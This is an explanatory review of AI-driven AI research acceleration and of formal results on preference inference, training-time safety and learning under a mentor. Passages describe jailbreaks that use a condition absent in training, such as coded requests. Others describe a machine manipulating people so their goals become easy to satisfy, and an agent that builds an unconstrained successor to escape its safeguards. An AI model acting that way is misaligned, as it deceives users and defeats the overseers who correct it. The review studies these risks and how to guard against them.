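| Absolute Zero | Task types and rewards | Pretraining; one trivial program | Solving and proposing tasks | A code interpreter | None reported |
| A-Evolve-Training | The training loop and the permitted changes | Pretraining | A score that people chose | Automatic evaluations | None in four rounds |
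| Navier–Stokes agents | Model and agent system | Pretraining; stored internet | Several versions of a known problem | Lean | Staff moved agents, passed on results and changed the model |
| Epoch's agents | Model, starting code and baseline | Pretraining | Beating the baseline | Test scores, then people | None reported |
| Kirgis and colleagues' agents | Model and agent software | Pretraining; the web | A research question and a conference's standards | AI reviewers, then the original authors | A bug fix, a longer deadline and a request to rewrite |

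People supplied the design and the objective for all six systems. Where a program could check results during the run, people did not need to, and the systems did well. AlphaZero is the only one that needed no human data, and it also had the most complete automated checker.

### Faster research with people still involved

Inside AI companies, agents usually work alongside people instead of replacing them. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings.

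The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

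$$L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or artificial, and $C$ is the computing power available for research. If AI made researchers four times as productive and nothing else changed, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also bought four times as much computing power, it would be four times as fast. Counting that extra power separately, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

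On either estimate, AI is now an important part of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that to double overall progress, AI would have to speed up the researchers themselves by much more, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. In a pilot experiment described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR also randomly assigned people to work with an older or a newer model and asked them to make a training script run faster. People using the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

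But an agent can make people ten times as productive and still need them. If a researcher spends one hour choosing an experiment and nine hours running it, an agent that takes over the nine hours makes her ten times as fast, but the project still stops if she doesn't choose the next experiment.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how much people still decide. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI found that its researchers used agents more at every stage of AI research between January and August 2026, but that agents still rarely did high-level planning. The Decoder reports that Anthropic said in June that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Both could be true if most directional decisions are small, such as which experiment to run next, and people still make the few large ones.

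### A formal limit or a missing verifier?

The no-free-lunch theorems apply in the same way to chess, fluid equations and AI research, and to people as well as agents. They therefore don't explain why agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years, but failed at questions that a few researchers had answered in months. If the lack of a human supervisor were the obstacle, the Navier–Stokes problem should have been at least as hard for the agents as those questions.

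The availability of verifiers fits the pattern better. Chen and colleagues rank the signals a system can use to judge its own work. Proof checkers rank first because they never accept a false proof. Tests and other programs that run the work come next. They are reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges, such as a language model that grades essays, rank third, and a model's own confidence ranks last. Chen and colleagues find that systems with higher-ranked signals improve more, though they describe this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law.

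AI research allows a comparison of different verifiers within one subject. Google's AlphaEvolve proposes programs, and automatic tests score them. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices and schedule work in data centres, which Google now uses in developing AI. Papers are harder to score. In one study that Chen and colleagues describe, an automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as equal to the average human conference submission. Reviewers who also examined the underlying material found this assessment too favourable.

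Even a little outside checking can help. In another experiment in the survey, language models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without external feedback. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly rephrased what they had already written. Adding a single verification step in the third round made the amount of new content rise again.

Still, a verifier is not enough. A proof checker can reject bad proofs, but it can't guide the search for good ones. A random network connected to Lean would not have solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours. The agents that did also needed an enormous amount of computing and what they had learned from human mathematics. Epoch's agents had a score to improve, yet they invented nothing comparable to the human method. Their verifier was much worse than a proof checker, because each measurement required an expensive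 training run and chance could change the result. Prime Intellect ran many agents on an AI research task with clear feedback, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The best combined ingredients similar to ones already in the literature.

The models' current abilities also explain part of the pattern. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents needed to redesign the research, but they added caveats to their claims instead. Using this criticism better might have helped them more than having a better critic. Kirgis and colleagues warn, however, that both papers were bad, so the AI reviewers might simply reject everything.

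Such weaknesses can disappear quickly. Dupoux and colleagues complained that AI systems learn essentially nothing once deployed. But Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Newer models have already replaced the ones in the two research tests, so the agents' failures in mid-2026 are weak evidence of a permanent limit.

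### How far can people withdraw?

Chen and colleagues present a case against runaway self-improvement, based partly on the claim that systems degrade when they train on their own output without an outside signal. That argument relies partly on the claim about outside data that Zenil and colleagues have since corrected. It also does not apply to most practical systems because, according to the survey, nobody has to run a completely closed loop.

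Another part concerns computing power. In a study cited by Chen and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to examine whether additional research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Their results suggest that it can under one analysis, but not under another that accounts for the size of the largest training runs. If the second analysis is right, self-improvement will be slower than some people expect. People still wouldn't be indispensable, because hiring more of them would not supply the missing chips either.

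The sceptics' remaining point is that models lack research taste, the ability to pick problems worth working on. There is good evidence for this. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic when they judged the soundness of 1,099 research proposals. Chen and colleagues add that researchers must not only judge proposed directions but also notice when a question is no longer worth answering, which no verifier in their ranking can detect. A-Evolve-Training detected that its development score had become misleading, but it had no way to assess whether a higher leaderboard score was worth pursuing.

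Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, takes a position between the sceptics and those who expect an intelligence explosion. Lambert accepts that models will become central to their own development, but an explosion also requires each round of improvement to make the next one larger, without friction building up, and Lambert expects plenty of friction. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on a test, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together. Most of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last one to three per cent of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. Lambert therefore expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

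METR's finding eight months later counts against that forecast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace and that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. But as Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which is where Lambert expected agents to do well. That evidence does not yet show whether agents can balance many aims without a single score to guide them.

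## Are there things no learner can get right without human input?

People supplied the objective for all six systems compared above. Formal results show that a system can't work out what people want just by watching them. Other results show that a learner needs outside help to avoid mistakes it cannot undo. Neither conclusion depends on assuming that all possible worlds are equally likely, so the usual objection to the averaged no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply.

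### Salad at lunch, cake at dinner

Inverse reinforcement learning means trying to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Its methods usually assume that people do what is best for them, apart from random slips. But many human mistakes, such as forgetting things or planning badly, are systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer if it does not know how rational the person is.

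They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$.

Suppose a man chooses between salad and cake twice a day, and always has salad at lunch and cake at dinner. He may want either food at either meal, so there are four possible goals. A planner maps each goal to one of the four possible behaviours, so there are $4^4 = 256$ planners and 1,024 pairs of a goal and a planner. A pair fits the observations if its planner maps its goal to the observed behaviour. The planner can map the other three goals to any behaviour, so $4^3 = 64$ planners fit each goal. The observations therefore rule out 768 of the 1,024 pairs, but leave 64 for each of the four goals.

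One remaining explanation is that he wants what he eats. Another is that he wants salad at both meals but has no willpower by the evening. A machine that shops for him should buy cake in the first case and perhaps not in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would not help. Any behaviour is compatible with any goal, because for each goal there is some planner that would produce that behaviour. They also cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a machine does in this position, its regret for some goal is at least half the largest possible.

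The machine could ask the man what he wants, but his answers are behaviour too. If he says he regrets eating the cake at dinner, the machine has to assume that he is sincere and that his later opinion counts for more than his choice at the time.

### Simple explanations and wrong ones

A preference for simplicity picks out $f_1$ in the nineteen-number problem, so one might hope that it would pick out the right goal here. Armstrong and Mindermann show why it doesn't. Anyone who has a goal and a planner can calculate the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three strange pairs come close to this minimum:

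- The man wants nothing in particular, and his planner produces his usual behaviour regardless.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, and always picks the action with the highest score.
- He wants to avoid exactly what he does, and always picks the action with the lowest score.

Each needs only a description of his behaviour and a line or two of code. Any sensible pair can also be changed so that the goal is reversed and the planner reverses it back. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is about equally short, so simplicity cannot reliably distinguish what a person wants most from what they want least.

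These results assume a reasonable programming language, because a rigged language could give the right explanation the shortest code. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either.

The right explanation is only conjectured to be more complex than the strange ones. The argument for this is that a full account of someone's biases has to contain a lot of detail, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what they will pay and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false and the right explanation is among the shortest, the mirror image and the three strange pairs are still rival explanations.

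Another observation could expose a wrong guess in the nineteen-number problem, but not here, because all the remaining pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. A learner could therefore predict the man perfectly without knowing what he wants.

### Once or continually?

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing pieces normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree that someone has acted irrationally, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some of these assumptions. They hope that with a few of them a learner could infer the rest from data. One method they consider promising starts by treating people as rational apart from random errors, then adjusts its model of how people plan to fit people's systematic mistakes.

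People could supply assumptions like these once, when they design the system. A language model may learn many of them in pretraining, because human writing often mentions people acting against their better judgement. Somebody still has to decide that people's judgements about behaviour should count, and whose. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

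The learner also needs data about particular people, and has to keep collecting this data if their wants change. The data must come from humans, directly or indirectly, because the question is about humans. But the man supplies some of it just by eating, and no engineer has to be involved.

A person's thinking, as well as their behaviour, could be evidence of what they want. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is one of 990 pairs he could have, so on the cards alone she is almost certain to win, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants the money and trusts the odds, or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, trusts his confidence and wants him to win. Her action is the same either way, but her thinking is different, so an observer who could examine it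 might be able to tell which it was. The observer would have to know what the signals in Alice's brain mean, which also requires assumptions.

A system that can influence people can also spoil its own evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that assigns a small probability to the hypothesis that people's real goals are whatever they pursue after it has manipulated them. If it can make them pursue something very easy to provide, it may estimate that manipulating them is the best option. Later observations would then seem to confirm that it was serving them well.

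### Safe only in training

A similar ambiguity affects attempts to train AI systems to behave safely. Developers train a model on safe answers and expect it to give safe answers in use. Ebtekar and colleagues adapt Goodman's "grue" to show how this could fail. Let $E$ be any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding afterwards, and call an answer "saferous" if it is safe while $E$ holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe answer in training is also saferous, so the training data fit the rules "give safe answers" and "give saferous answers" equally well.

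They suggest that most jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safety training, can be seen as introducing such a condition. For example, if every dangerous request in training was in ordinary English, a user might try one in a secret code.

Evidence can separate "safe" from "saferous" because they predict different answers once $E$ fails, whereas the man's possible goals all predicted the same behaviour. Developers could add coded requests to the training data, though this rules out only one of the possible conditions. A preference for simpler rules also helps, because defining "saferous" requires defining both "safe" and $E$. But the model might instead learn a cruder rule, such as refusing requests that look like the ones it refused in training, which could well be simpler than a full account of what is safe.

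A second program could search for conditions under which the model fails, so the search does not require a person. But to recognise a failure, the program needs a standard for what counts as safe, and that standard depends on what people want.

### Two unmarked buttons

A machine has to press one of two unmarked buttons. One lets it carry on, and the other ends the run. If it presses the left button with probability $q$, it survives with probability $q$ when the left button is the good one and $1-q$ when the right one is. One of these probabilities must be 1/2 or less, so no rule can guarantee better than even odds. The machine can't learn from a mistake either, because the mistake ends the run. A machine that guessed at twenty unrelated pairs of buttons would survive them all about once in a million runs.

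*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and classifies earlier research by how it avoids the difficulty. Most of it assumes that the learner can recover from any mistake, for instance because someone resets it to the start. The learner would then need at most one failure to find out which button is which. Other work gives the learner prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or one course of action known to be safe, and the remaining option is outside help.

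For one pair of buttons, a single bit of information is enough. A person could supply it, but only if they knew something about the buttons. A wiring diagram, an accurate simulator, or the wreck of an earlier machine that pressed the left button could also supply it.

### Agents that try everything

The button problem is artificial, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a much more general result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). They study agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every world whose probabilities a computer can calculate. An agent is "optimal" in this sense if it does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, even if that is a pit it can't escape.

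Even this undemanding goal is dangerous. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent keeps having the chance to pull a certain lever, but stops after pulling it ten times.
2. In some other computable world, everything has been the same so far, but the eleventh pull brings the highest possible reward for ever.
3. The agent has to become optimal in that world too, so it cannot stop at ten. By the same reasoning, it cannot stop at any other number.
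4. If each pull has a probability of at least $\epsilon$ of destroying the agent, it survives $k$ pulls with a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^k$, which shrinks to zero.

If $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, the agent has less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000 pulls. Under the theorem, the agent will eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer cause its own destruction. This assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly the highest possible reward forever. An agent that had found such a way could safely stop exploring.

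Cohen and colleagues' result shows that an agent without a helper cannot have both safety and a guarantee of eventually finding the best strategy, but it does not show that such an agent is doomed. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question. By not jumping, he had in effect given up on becoming optimal in every possible world, which is the sensible response to the theorem. AIXI, the theoretical agent that a bad prior can trap in a poor routine, may also stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth it, and Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable.

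### Learning from a mentor

A more modest aim is for the agent to do as well as a mentor that can show it what to do or take control for a while. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all deliberate exploration to its mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from handing over control, the more likely it is to do so. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of a handover falls to zero. The mentor does not have to recognise every dangerous action, as long as it does not take any. It could be a human, or an existing program that people trust to be safe even though it isn't very good at the task.

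In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the agent more cautious when it acts for itself. It judges its options by the less favourable of the world models it still considers plausible. This agent too reaches at least the mentor's level while asking for help less and less often. Cohen and Hutter expect even a very pessimistic agent to do modestly better than a human mentor, because people very often fail to exploit patterns that, on the evidence available to them, are 99% likely to be real.

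An agent can become more skilled than its mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy for worlds with a finite number of states. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent can become optimal even though the mentor never does.

### How often must it ask?

Real situations seldom repeat exactly, so an agent that asks a mentor for help has to decide when an earlier answer still applies. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when an agent can do this. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities. The agent never learns how risky its actions were and gets information only by asking the mentor what to do.

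Their first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks to zero as runs get longer, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor would never cause one.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the answer for one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least nine-tenths of the sections remain unknown, so it chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. In a typical version of the construction, each wrong choice carries an average risk of one in 40,000. The agent's chance of surviving is then about

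$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{77{,}000}.$$

The second theorem is positive, and needs three conditions:

- The mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class of rules with limited capacity, so that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. For some classes, the situations must also be partly random, instead of being chosen by an adversary.
- What is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.
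- The agent can tell how far its present situation is from those it has asked about.

The agent then weights the candidate rules by their past success, much as Schurz's meta-inductive learner weights methods. It follows them in familiar situations and asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar ones, and occasionally at random. Suppose each situation is described by $n$ numbers and the run has $T$ steps. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Both go to zero as $T$ grows, although the total number of questions keeps increasing.

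This result covers only survival, and an agent can be very safe without achieving anything. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend it to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where actions have permanent effects. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so a permanent mistake at the beginning counts against the agent even if it does its best afterwards. Under similar conditions, the agent's average shortfall per step relative to the mentor goes to zero, and the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$.

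The share of steps that need help can fall extremely slowly. When one number describes a situation, a run has to be 16 times as long to halve that share. With ten numbers, it has to be about four million times as long, and a camera image contains far more than ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. Their algorithm also has to detect unfamiliar situations, and they note that nobody has a perfect method for doing so.

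In practice, an agent may be able to learn for itself when it needs help. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns to recognise states it cannot recover from, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. It tries to avoid those states and asks for help if it enters one. On a set of control tasks, it needed fewer interventions than existing methods. The robot arm still needs outside help to get the object back on the table, but another robot could provide it.

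### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent cautious by having it believe that its rewards, which actually lie between 0 and 1, could fall as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it sees little to gain from a novel plan and a lot to lose.

If the agent gives a probability of $p$ to getting $-L$ for ever, its expected reward is at most

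$$1 - (L+1)p.$$

Whenever the expected reward drops to $-1$ or below, the agent hands control to a mentor. With $L = 1{,}000$, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough to trigger this. The agent also hands over control at random to learn from its mentors, with a probability of 1/10 at step 1,000 and 1/100 at step 1,000,000. These random handovers get longer, but so slowly that the share of time under a mentor's control falls to zero. The agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on nearly all steps.

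The safety theorem concerns any event that a program can recognise. If the shortest such program has $K$ bits and

$$L \ge 2^{K+C}$$

for some constant $C$, the agent will not cause the event while acting on its own unless a mentor has caused it first. It therefore doesn't need a list of possible catastrophes. This works because even an ideal learner cannot rule out that something unprecedented will have terrible consequences.

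For an event that takes 100 bits to recognise, $L$ has to be more than $10^{30}$. The bound on how often the agent will hand over for safety grows in proportion to $L$, so at that size the bound is useless for a run of any realistic length. Like Solomonoff induction, the agent is also impossible to run exactly.

The handcuffs also block good novelties. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that they may prevent the agent from achieving outcomes that require superhuman performance beyond any mentor's ability. This limits how far such an agent can improve, but the limit comes from the mentors' abilities and would apply equally if the mentors were machines. More capable or adventurous mentors might relax it, provided someone could establish that they were safe. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

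### Does the mentor have to be human?

None of the theorems about mentors requires the mentor to be human. Mathematically, a mentor is a rule for choosing actions, and Ebtekar and Cohen explicitly allow "trusted AI policies". They also describe a 2018 scheme by William Saunders and colleagues in which a person blocks catastrophic actions only until a program trained on those interventions takes over. The program may fail, though, on dangers unlike those in its training data.

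A simulator can replace a mentor if it accurately models the dangers that matter, but someone or something must have learned about those dangers first. For ordinary accidents, the knowledge can come from other machines. If one of a company's thousand identical delivery robots drives into a canal and is lost, the other 999 can learn to avoid the same mistake.

People have a more distinctive role in deciding what counts as a catastrophe. If a robot flattens a flower bed to save two minutes, the damage is irreversible, but whether it matters depends on what the owner wants. A mentor can show a learner what to avoid by example, without defining catastrophe, but only if the mentor already avoids the things people would mind. Choosing a suitable mentor therefore requires information about human preferences, even if the mentor is a program.

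Some disasters would leave no survivors to learn from them, so a human mentor has no experience of them either. People can only reason about them from smaller accidents and from what they know about how the world works, and a program with the same knowledge could do that too.
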